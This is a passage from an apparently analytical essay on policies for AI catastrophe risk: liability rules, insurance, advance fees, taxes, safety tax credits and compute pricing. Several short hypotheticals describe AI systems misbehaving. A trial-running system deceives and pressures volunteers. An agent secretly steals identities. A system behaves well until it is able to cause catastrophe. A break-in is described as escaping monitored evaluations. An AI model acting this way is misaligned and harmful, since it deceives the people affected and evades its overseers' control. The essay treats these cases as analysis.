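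*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, breaks down grants by the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science. About 6% a year went to robustness, meaning systems that keep working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Fairness and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, each got about 2%. If those shares applied to all federal AI research, which is only a guess, the three subjects would get about $330 million a year. The foundation's grants specifically for AI safety research were much smaller, at $20 million in a 2023 announcement that Shulman and Thornley mention.

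Charitable spending is even harder to estimate. ARI, a US advocacy group, says philanthropic funding for testing and assuring AI systems is limited, but gives no total.

Developers have promised computing power for safety more often than they have published safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent systems, over four years. The pledge doesn't show how much OpenAI spent, and the company disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan's figure of 5% for safety research is an assumption.

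| Yearly amount | What it counts | Proposed or actual |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500 billion | Jones's low case as he states it | Proposed |
| $100 billion | A level that Jones calls straightforward to justify | Proposed |
| $33 billion | His low case as a total, spread over ten years | Proposed |
| $1 billion | AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's package | Proposed |
| $109 billion | US private investment in AI, 2024 (CSIS) | Actual, for all purposes |
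| $3.3 billion | US federal non-defence AI research, 2025 (CSIS) | Actual, for all purposes |

If 5% of US private investment in AI in 2024 had gone to safety, that would have been $5.5 billion, a sixth of the smaller version of Jones's low case. Spending $100 billion would have required nearly as much as that year's entire investment. Developers may already spend more between them than Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion, but that figure is for public research and governance, which developers' spending on their own products can't fully replace.

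### Would the money work?

Most of the disagreement is about how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years costs each American about $3,000. To break even at $10 million per life, it has to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points. On Jones's curve, it lowers a 1% risk by only 0.012 points. But Jones set that curve by guessing the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, and it is a poor guide to smaller amounts. If the best projects are also the first to get money, the early billions could easily reduce the risk by two or three times as much as the curve implies. They could also reduce it by less, if partial protection is nearly useless and small programmes achieve almost nothing.

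Jones accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over effectiveness values from 0% to 99%, treating each as equally likely. This assumption is optimistic, because it implies that in half of the simulations, spending a year's GDP removes at least half of the removable risk.

A better response is to try things out first. Suppose a $100 billion programme has a 10% chance of bringing benefits worth $500 billion and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is only $50 billion, so society shouldn't fund it. But a $1 billion pilot that showed whether the programme would work would be worth $39 billion after its own cost, because it has a 10% chance of leading to a net gain of $400 billion. The pilot is useful only if its results arrive before the danger does. Lashkari notes more generally that decisions about AI and information about its dangers arrive together over time, which Jones's one-time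 choice leaves out.

A serious objection to spending $100 billion on research next year is that there may be too few qualified people to do the work. If only 2,000 researchers are qualified and each earns $500,000, $1 billion would employ them all, and doubling the budget would just double their pay.

The shortage of alignment specialists is a weaker objection to safety spending as a whole. Computing power, secure data centres and delay all cost a lot but require few such specialists, and companies can move staff from other work, as Anthropic did with its product engineers. Higher pay also attracts newcomers, though training a good researcher takes years. Gan finds that early spending is worth more, which is a reason to avoid a slow build-up, so the sensible course is probably to expand computing and security quickly and research staff more gradually.

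### Valuing very large risks

The official $10 million figure comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to risks a hundred times larger. People cannot pay for large reductions at the same rate, because they would run out of money. Under the preferences Jones assumes, someone with an income of $85,000 would pay about $990 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, close to the $1,000 that the official figure implies. To remove a 1% risk, they would pay about $46,000 if they had to pay within a single year, less than half the $100,000 that the official figure implies.

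Spreading the payments over ten years brings the total back up to about $89,000, so for a 1% risk the problem is fairly small. For a 10% risk it is large, because ten years of payments would come to about $460,000 instead of $1 million.

Some health economists would start from a lower figure. When Shulman and Thornley repeat their calculation with $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion instead of $646 billion, which only just covers the cost of their package.

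There are also reasons to spend more. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Most people care about what happens after they die, and would think it worse if nobody were left. The US figures also leave out people in other countries. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious numbers, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but not for a group of countries that shares the cost.

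### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths if AI would cure diseases. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of living Americans will die of ordinary causes within ten years, or about 0.66% a year. If advanced AI would halve that rate as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by 0.33 percentage points. A year's pause would then have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.33 percentage points to be worthwhile. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would have to lower it by more than about 1 in 8,000.

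This makes long delays hard to justify if the risk is small or the extra time achieves little. But the hurdle is probably too high, because many of the people who die each year are old and have fewer years to lose than the average victim of a catastrophe, and cures would take time to reach patients even after AI discovered them. Counting future generations lowers the hurdle further, since a delay would only postpone AI's benefits to them, while extinction would eliminate those benefits.

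Some safety spending causes no delay. In Gan's model, when the computing power for safety is diverted from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. Patients would wait no longer for a cure, though today's users would get worse service for a while. Lashkari, however, thinks most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to separate risk reduction from changes in development.

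## Policies that make developers bear the cost

In the running example, society would want $100 million a year spent on safety. A developer with $100 billion in assets would spend $91 million if α is 1.2, but only $36 million if α is 1.05, because it ignores the part of any loss that it couldn't pay. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to close that gap. Making the developer pay after an accident means nobody has to forecast the risk, but the payment can't exceed what the developer owns. That limit matters much less if the developer pays in advance, though someone then has to estimate the risk.

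### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only that the developer's system caused the harm and how much harm it did. Under negligence, the court must also decide what a careful developer would have done. Under both rules, the developer pays after the accident, and victims can't collect more than the developer has.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues for strict liability because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built that kind of system. Under strict liability, developers have to consider that question themselves, because they pay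 if they get the answer wrong.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. He points out that courts can find that releasing a product was itself careless, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages.

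He objects to strict liability mainly because it ignores benefits to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, however much good the model did elsewhere. Under negligence, a court can weigh that good against the harm.

Victims may struggle to prove carelessness when nobody outside the developer knows how it trained the model. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness if the model did something close to a crime, or make the developer prove that it had been careful. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would go further by making developers pay for some harms however careful they had been. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities.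 To make the developer pay, the victims would have to show that the conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, because enough care removes the liability. One of his examples is a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can choose between three packages of precautions:

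| Cost of precautions | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest package, which costs $10 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose either of the others. This is true of the $50 million package if a court would accept it as reasonable care, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But a developer that cared only about money would rather spend $10 million and risk losing everything than spend $200 million. A court that insisted on the $200 million package, which is best for society, would therefore get the $10 million package, which is the worst of the three.

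Both rules can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a record of worrying test results helps victims prove that the developer knew about them. Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability removes only part of this problem, since evidence of fault can still lead to punitive damages.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most ambitious proposal uses small accidents to charge for large ones. When an AI system does harm that the developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. He explained the idea to AXRP with a system that runs a clinical trial. With some added numbers, the calculation could go like this:

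1. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. A few hundred fall ill, and ordinary damages come to $100 million.
2. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per death, that is an expected loss of $1 billion for which no victim could collect.
3. The court also finds that there was a one-in-five chance of a payable accident like this one. For the developer to pay $1 billion on average, the punitive damages must be $5 billion.

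Weil would charge more in cases where the precautions that could have prevented the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely.

The method solves the problem of the developer's limited assets only if the hidden risk is fairly small. Weil also mentions a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, this risk adds $80 billion to the expected loss and $400 billion to the award, which few developers could pay. He accepts that some near misses would lead to awards too big to collect.

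Juries would have to estimate how likely a disaster had seemed when the developer released the system. Weil thinks these estimates could be poor and still give developers the right incentive, as long as the errors weren't biased in one direction. Trout replied in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the estimates would be so erratic that a developer might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety.

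An AI system might also behave well until it is able to cause a catastrophe, leaving no near miss to sue over beforehand. Weil concedes this and says such risks would need other policies. He hopes similar systems would fail in smaller ways first, and he points out that the prospect of punitive damages could change developers' behaviour even if no court ever awarded them. But he worries that developers might eliminate the failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of disaster.

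The July break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind, but Hugging Face chose not to sue. Larger awards might have persuaded the company to sue.

US law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 50 times ordinary damages. Weil doubts that judges will change these rules and thinks state legislatures are more likely to do so, although constitutional limits could still apply.

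### Insurance that makes developers more careful

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy the system only if it could find and afford enough insurance to cover that harm. Even founders who dismissed the danger would have to persuade an insurer that they were right.

But insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent claims outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect a company, set conditions, charge more for bad practice, leave the company to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

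The effect of insurance on the developer's spending depends on how the premium is set. Suppose α is 1.05 and the developer in the running example insures the part of each loss between $1 billion and $51 billion. If the premium is the same however safe the developer is, its best spending falls from $36 million to $19 million. If the premium falls in step with the risk, its best spending rises to $38 million.

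Insurance has a larger benefit if the developer was underestimating the danger. A developer that did not consider the part of any loss above $1 billion would spend $14 million without insurance and $34 million with accurately priced cover. This fits Trout's conclusion that insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt non-customers, because customers exert little pressure to prevent them and psychological biases are strongest there.

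Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few largest developers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to want strict inspections, and a sole insurer can't lose customers to a more lenient one. Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they leave the risk with that company. He expects that such a mutual would not form without a law.

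Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from any law that makes developers buy insurance. However, the company did not fund his article, and it might face competition from a mutual with a monopoly.

Past programmes show how easily pricing goes wrong. Trout explained in 2024 that the US government once indemnified nuclear operators for a fee that depended only on each plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely didn't lower the fee. Private nuclear insurers did better, because their premiums depended partly on safety inspections. The government's support for terrorism insurance doesn't reward care in advance either, because insurers pay no premium for it and the government recovers money through surcharges only after an attack.

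*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, uses the more recent example of cyber insurance to argue that liability and insurance are limited as ways to regulate AI safety. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already questioned how well insurers regulate their customers in general. Trout summarises such critics as saying that insurers have underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

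The box-ticking problem would be serious for AI. If an insurer had asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether it monitored its AI agents, the company could truthfully have described a lot of monitoring, but none of it covered the evaluations that led to the July break-in. The insurer would have needed its own inspectors to find that gap.

### A fee set by a survey of experts

No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, so Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government cover them and charge developers in advance. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster was.

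The survey would reward honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Suppose 40% say the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1%, but respondents predicted on average that 25% would say so. That answer is more common than predicted, so the people who gave it earn a bonus. People usually estimate that a view is more common if they hold it themselves, so each respondent does best by answering honestly if most others do.

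Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, but the developer might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. His other safeguard, a large majority of independent experts, seems more reliable.

The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if most of them share a mistaken belief about the tail, they will report it honestly and the fee will be wrong. The fee must also depend on more than the size of the training run. Otherwise, a developer that doubled its safety spending would pay the same fee as before, which would repeat the nuclear programme's mistake.

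Because the developer pays the fee before anything goes wrong, the fee can reflect losses far larger than the developer's assets. These include extinction, for which neither the developer nor the government could compensate anyone. Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research and give more public money to projects that several developers choose to support.

### Making rivals cover the excess

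If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, Friedman would instead make the other developers cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability, and he took the idea from state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurer fails.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, so a safer company would owe less for its rivals' accidents. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power and AI revenue, similar to the one the US government uses to charge banks for deposit insurance. The formula would be easy to apply, but both inputs measure a developer's size rather than its care, so a large developer with excellent containment would owe more than a small reckless one.

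The company that caused the accident would still lose at most everything it owned, so shared liability gives it no direct reason to take more care. Any improvement has to come from its rivals. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, agree on audits and share alignment tools. They might also form mutual insurers, as many large US law firms have.

Developers may have little financial reason to monitor each other. Suppose there are five equal developers with $100 billion each. If one lost everything, the other four could cover at most $400 billion more. When α is 1.05, the expected loss in that range is only $17 million a year before any safety spending, or about $4 million for each rival. That would not pay for much monitoring, and each rival would prefer to let the others do it. About 92% of the expected loss above the first developer's assets would still fall on the public.

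Cooperation could also turn into collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. But developers allowed to agree on slower releases for safety could also use the delay to keep prices high, and a regulator might struggle to tell the two motives apart. Sharing the cost of damages also gives every developer an interest in the developer at fault winning its case, even though rivals' engineers may be best able to explain what it did wrong.

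Friedman's simplest protection against moral hazard is to make rivals pay only after the company responsible has run out of money. He worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, so he also considers making rivals pay once a fixed threshold is reached and treating their payments as loans that the company must repay.

### Taxes when beliefs differ

A Pigouvian tax directly charges those who harm others for the harm they cause. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he thinks a tax suits AI less well. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

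*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) identifies a problem even for a regulator that has its own estimate of the harm. In the paper's model, a developer can release a system to everyone immediately or test it on a limited number of people first. The test may show how harmful the system is, and the developer then decides whether to release it fully. Developers are usually more optimistic than the regulator.

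Suppose the developer earns $10 from each user, the regulator expects $12 of harm to others, and the developer expects $8. If the developer is taxed afterwards for the actual harm, it expects to pay $8 and releases the system. If it must pay the regulator's estimate of $12 in advance, it doesn't release the system.

Even with the tax in advance, an optimistic developer will expose too many people to the system during testing, because it expects good results and so values the test more than the regulator does. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that values the results 50% more will run a test 2.25 times as large as the regulator would choose.

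The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. But optimistic developers would pay more tax, so they would pretend to be worried. With a single rate for everyone, some developers would run tests that are too large and others would run tests that are too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the test, then allow or forbid full release depending on the results. In their model, this gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes, and even if the developer couldn't pay for the damage. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted a similar approach, called a regulatory sandbox, for new financial products.

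The result assumes that the regulator's beliefs are the right ones to act on. If the regulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic, the limit will be too loose or too strict. The model also deals with how many people use a system, not how much the developer spends on making it safe. A limit on users would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during an internal test.

### Charging enough to stop a race

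Paying in advance matters even more when developers are racing. In Tan's model, fear of a shared disaster doesn't discourage a developer from going first, because it suffers the disaster whoever causes it. A liability that falls only on the developer that deploys would discourage it. If AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π, deployment costs I and the loser gets a share S of the value, the payoffs imply that the liability must be at least

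((1 − 2S)πV − I)/(1 − π)

Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion and is 90% likely to be safe, deployment costs $10 billion, and the loser gets nothing. Liability must then be at least $800 billion to deter deployment. A developer with $100 billion couldn't pay that, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't stop it. It could pay an advance charge of $80 billion, which would have the same effect as the full liability. If AGI were worth only $20 billion, a liability of $80 billion would be enough, and ordinary damages could work because the developer could pay them.

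### How much of the gap each policy closes

The next table shows the yearly spending, in millions of dollars, that would be best for the developer with $100 billion in assets under each policy. The best amount for society is $100 million in every case. A "charge" could be punitive damages, an indemnity fee or a tax, as long as it shrinks when the developer reduces its risk.

| Policy | α = 1.2 | α = 1.05 |
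|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 91 | 36 |
| Plus $50 billion of accurately priced insurance above its assets | 92 | 38 |
| Plus shared liability among five equal developers that agree on what is best for the group | 94 | 42 |
| Plus a charge for half of the loss above its assets | 96 | 71 |
| Plus a charge for all of the loss above its assets | 100 | 100 |
| Negligence, if courts require $50 million of care | 50 | 50 |
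| Negligence, if courts require $100 million of care | 100 | 100 |

Insurance and shared liability do little at an α of 1.05 because most of the uncounted loss comes from accidents too big for any of the companies to pay for. A charge can do much more if it is the right size. Before any safety spending, the loss above the developer's assets comes to $33 million a year if α is 1.2 and $214 million if α is 1.05. A regulator that set the charge for an α of 1.2 when α was actually 1.05 would raise the developer's spending only from $36 million to $48 million.

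Collecting the whole charge through punitive damages would also lead to some verdicts far out of proportion to the harm. With an α of 1.05, the developer has about 19 incidents a year, so courts would have to award about $11 million in punitive damages for each, even though half of the incidents do less than $2 million of harm.

A negligence rule does as well as a perfect charge if the courts know the right level of care. Otherwise, it can do worse than strict liability. At an α of 1.2, a court that required only $50 million of care would let the developer cut its spending by $41 million. Courts could also require too much care. At an α of 1.05, the developer would meet any standard up to about $173 million, because ignoring it would cost more.

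### What is law, and the case for safe harbours

As of October 2026, American developers paid for harm to others mainly through ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have begun to hear the first major group of cases about general-purpose AI models, including several over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse but do not charge them for the risk.

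Weil's proposal for punitive damages, Trout's for a mandate and indemnity, and Friedman's for shared liability do not appear to have become law anywhere. Rhode Island's SB 358 was still a bill when Weil defended it in June 2025.

Dean Ball has proposed reducing one kind of liability in return for better safety practices. Under his plan, the government would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers each year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would get a safe harbour, meaning victims couldn't sue it when customers misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

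Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't compensate the victims of fraudsters who use their lines. He also thinks private organisations would keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that competition between them would encourage better standards. A safe harbour could also make developers more willing to look for danger, since a worrying test result would be less useful to someone suing them.

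Developers would choose, and presumably pay, the organisations that certify them, so a lenient organisation could attract more customers, at least until the government revoked its licence. Revocation would end the protection for every developer it had certified. Certification would affect spending much as negligence liability does, except that a private organisation would set the standard instead of a court. If the standard required $50 million of care, a developer facing only misuse claims would have no legal reason to spend more.

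Ball suggests that the safe harbour could weaken or disappear for very large harms, such as those above $500 million in property damage. That would preserve some incentive to prevent the worst misuse, but only up to the limit of the developer's assets. His safe harbour would not cover claims over systems that escape the developer's control or that the developer uses internally, so OpenAI could not have used it against a claim from Hugging Face.

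## Policies that fund or require safety directly

With a charge, the government sets a price on harm and each developer decides how much safety that price justifies. Governments can also limit a dangerous activity, require a minimum of care, or pay for some of the safety themselves. These policies can work even if no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but the government has to know what to limit, require or buy.

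### A limit or a charge

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares limiting an activity with charging for it. A regulator that knows exactly how much firms would lose by cutting back can get the same result either way. The choice matters when the regulator must set the rule before it knows how much they would lose.

Suppose each risky training run a developer carries out in a year is worth $1 million less to it than the one before, and the tenth is worth $10 million on average. In some years every run is worth $3 million more than this, and in others $3 million less. The developer knows which kind of year it is, but the regulator doesn't. The tenth run also does $10 million of expected harm to other people, so the regulator considers either charging $10 million per run or allowing at most ten runs a year. With the charge, the developer carries out 13 runs in a good year and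 seven in a bad one.

The table shows society's average yearly loss, compared with a regulator that knew everything.

| Harm from each run | Charge of $10 million a run | Limit of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every run | $0 | $4.5 million |
| $2 million more for each further run | $6 million | $1.5 million |

When every run is equally harmful, the charge always leads to the right number of runs. When the harm rises steeply, the extra runs in a good year do far more damage than the charge covers, so the limit does better. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge is

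σ²(c − d)/(2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the part of the developer's gain that the regulator can't see, c is how fast the gain falls with each extra run, and d is how fast the harm rises. A limit is better whenever d is larger than c.

Uncertainty about the harm favours a limit over a charge if the most profitable runs are also the most dangerous, because a charge then allows the most runs when they do the most harm. That seems quite likely for AI, where greater capability increases both profit and danger. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour a limit, because a regulator that misjudges the harm will set either the limit or the charge at the wrong level.

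Either a charge or a limit can be the better policy when losses are heavy-tailed. If each run carries the same small chance of an enormous loss, twenty runs do twice the expected harm of ten. A charge works well in this case because the expected harm per run is constant, provided the developer pays in advance. The case for a limit is stronger when danger rises sharply past some level of capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to outside computers.

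### Tax credits for safety research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for developers' research on safety and security. It lists eight eligible areas, including alignment, protection against intruders, data privacy and bias. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy for managing risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that ARI was about to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

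The right credit rate equals the share of the expected loss that the developer ignores. At the level of spending that is best for society, the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss. A developer that counts only 46% of the loss saves 46 cents with that dollar, so it will spend it only if a credit covers the other 54 cents. In the running example, a developer with $100 billion in assets needs a 54% credit if α is 1.05 but only 8% if α is 1.2. ARI's 25% credit would raise the developer's spending from $36 million to $57 million if α is 1.05. If α is 1.2, it would raise spending from $91 million to $121 million, which is more than is best for society.

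The credit might also be worth much less than 25%. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates ARI's plan with a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on eligible research. The developer pays no tax on $10 million of its income, a quarter of what it spent. At the US corporate rate of 21%, this saves it $2.1 million, or about 5% of its spending, while a true 25% credit would save it $10 million. At an α of 1.05, a 5% credit would raise spending only from $36 million to $40 million. Haykel also suggests that developers without profits could receive the credit as a refund or transfer it to another company.

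In Haykel's example, the credit applies to all $40 million, not just the increase over the previous year. A developer that spent $40 million last year would therefore get no credit for spending the same again, but would get a credit on the whole sum if it spent one dollar more. Congress could reward only the increase, but it has already tried this with the existing research credit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* finds that the attempt has failed, and that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would. The credit's headline rates are 20% and 14%, but it is worth only about 8.2% on an additional investment.

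A flat credit also does little to shift spending toward preventing the largest losses. The isolation measures in the running example saved society $155 million a year, but a developer with $100 billion counted only $32 million of that. If isolation costs $60 million, a 25% credit lowers the developer's cost to $45 million, which is still too high for it to buy isolation. A 50% credit lowers the cost to $30 million, just below the $32 million the developer counts. ARI's credit might not cover isolation, because it pays for research and isolation is mostly a running cost.

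Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose combining a research credit with tax breaks for customers who buy safe products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, lists alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks and staff training as eligible work. The draft also proposed surcharges on developers that caused preventable harm, with the revenue spent on independent research. Taking back credits would do little to deter the worst accidents, because a developer bankrupted by an accident could not repay them.

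The model for an AI safety tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 US law that gave drug companies tax credits for research on rare diseases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that these companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they put the next dollar. Arbel expects a safety credit to work the same way when a research director decides which team gets the next batch of chips. He writes that OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, despite the pledge of 20%.

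A tax inspector can check whether a drug treats a rare disease, but has no comparable test for safety research. Arbel accepts that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability, so a company could label ordinary development as safety work. But he argues that developers already have ample reason to invest in capability, and that it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy to capability work.

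This reply deals with developers that want to do extra capability research, but a developer can also profit by relabelling research it already planned to do. If it had planned to spend $200 million on repairing practice tasks and improving reliability, calling this safety research would earn it $50 million under a 25% credit. Audits could catch crude cases, but much of this work serves both safety and capabilities.

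Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they pay for AI services with a safety certificate. The credit would reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, and it could be a powerful incentive. On $10 billion of sales, customers would save $1 billion a year, so a developer would willingly spend $100 million to qualify. But in the running example with an α of 1.05, taxpayers would give up $1 billion for $64 million of additional safety spending. A legal requirement would cost them far less. Arbel argues for credits partly because such requirements currently have little political support in Washington.

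He would add public honours for safety. As evidence, he cites a US workplace programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. But employers with good records are more likely to join, so the programme may account for only part of the difference. Injuries are also frequent enough for everyone to see whether precautions work, unlike AI catastrophes.

### Public research and what it replaces

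When a government pays for research that companies would have done anyway, it mostly saves them money. Suppose the developer in the running example would spend $36 million and the government buys $30 million of the same safety measures. The developer's best response is to cut its own spending to $6 million, which leaves the total unchanged. To reach the $100 million that would be best for society this way, the government would have to pay for all of it.

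This displacement has probably become a bigger problem since the Hugging Face break-in, because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to improve monitoring and containment. A public grant for a monitoring tool that OpenAI would have built within a few months achieves very little.

Governments can avoid displacing private spending by funding work that companies wouldn't do. No single developer would build the $60 million alignment tool alone, so public money for it wouldn't displace private spending. The same is true of ways to verify a treaty and ambitious alignment research with no use in current products. A national programme like the one in RAND's break-even study would do more good by funding projects like these than by helping developers secure their own systems.

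Public research can also make private spending more effective. If the research doubles the effect of each dollar the developer spends, halving the expected loss takes $50 million instead of $100 million.

| Tail index α | Private spending before and after | Society's remaining expected loss before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $91 million, then $85 million | $209 million, then $148 million |
| 1.05 | $36 million, then $46 million | $293 million, then $207 million |

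Society is safer in both cases, even though the developer spends less in one and more in the other. A fall in private spending therefore does not by itself show that public research has failed.

A more troubling argument is that preventing small accidents can reduce the pressure to prevent large ones. Visible accidents make companies, voters and governments take the danger seriously, and the break-in led to a pause and more spending on security. On this view, research that prevents such accidents only delays the response. But nobody can ensure that an accident stays small, and even small accidents hurt people. Developers can also learn from simulated accidents. The argument supports preparing policies before the next accident more than it supports letting one happen.

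### The price of computing power

Governments can also influence safety by making computing power dearer or cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's share of total performance is its chance of winning a race, and a disaster costs everyone. Leaving out constants, and using letters that have nothing to do with the tail index, the two outputs are:

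- performance p = (computing for performance)^b
- safety s = (computing for safety)^a / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster. If θ is positive, better systems are harder to make safe, a possibility that *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains in its summary of the model. When developers are identical, dearer computing makes a disaster less likely only if

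θ > a/b

To see why, suppose a developer halves both uses of computing. Safety changes by a factor of 0.5^(a − θb). If a and b are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%, so odds of 9 to 1 become 10.7 to 1. The developer does less safety work, but its weaker system needs much less. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1. (The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but its formal claim and its algebra both support this version.)

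Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Governments may change the price anyway for other reasons. The Bloomberg Tax opinion piece *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to let companies claim the US research credit for more of the computing power they rent. That would make both kinds of research cheaper, which under the model could increase the risk if θ is high.

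A government could instead subsidise computing for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can intensify the race and make disaster more likely. The result assumes that developers want performance only to win. If they also profit from better systems when they have no rivals, a subsidy may not be enough.

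When better performance makes safety much harder (high θ), the leader is often the best recipient of a moderate subsidy. A wider lead takes some pressure off the leader, while helping the follower narrows the gap and encourages both developers to skimp on safety. When θ is very high, it is better to subsidize neither. When θ is low, the follower can be the better recipient, because both developers are willing to invest in safety until one falls too far behind.

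Subsidizing the more cautious developer helps only in some cases. If caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the cautious developer when its rival thinks safety is very easy. The same subsidy can do harm if the two disagree less. If caution means caring more about the damage from a disaster, subsidizing the less cautious developer is often better, because it cuts fewer corners when it gets ahead, and the cautious one doesn't cut many when it falls behind.

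Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. The claims are most useful as a warning that helping a responsible company may not make the world safer. A government would do better to offer cheap computing in return for a verified level of safety, but Jensen and colleagues leave this kind of contract for future work.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

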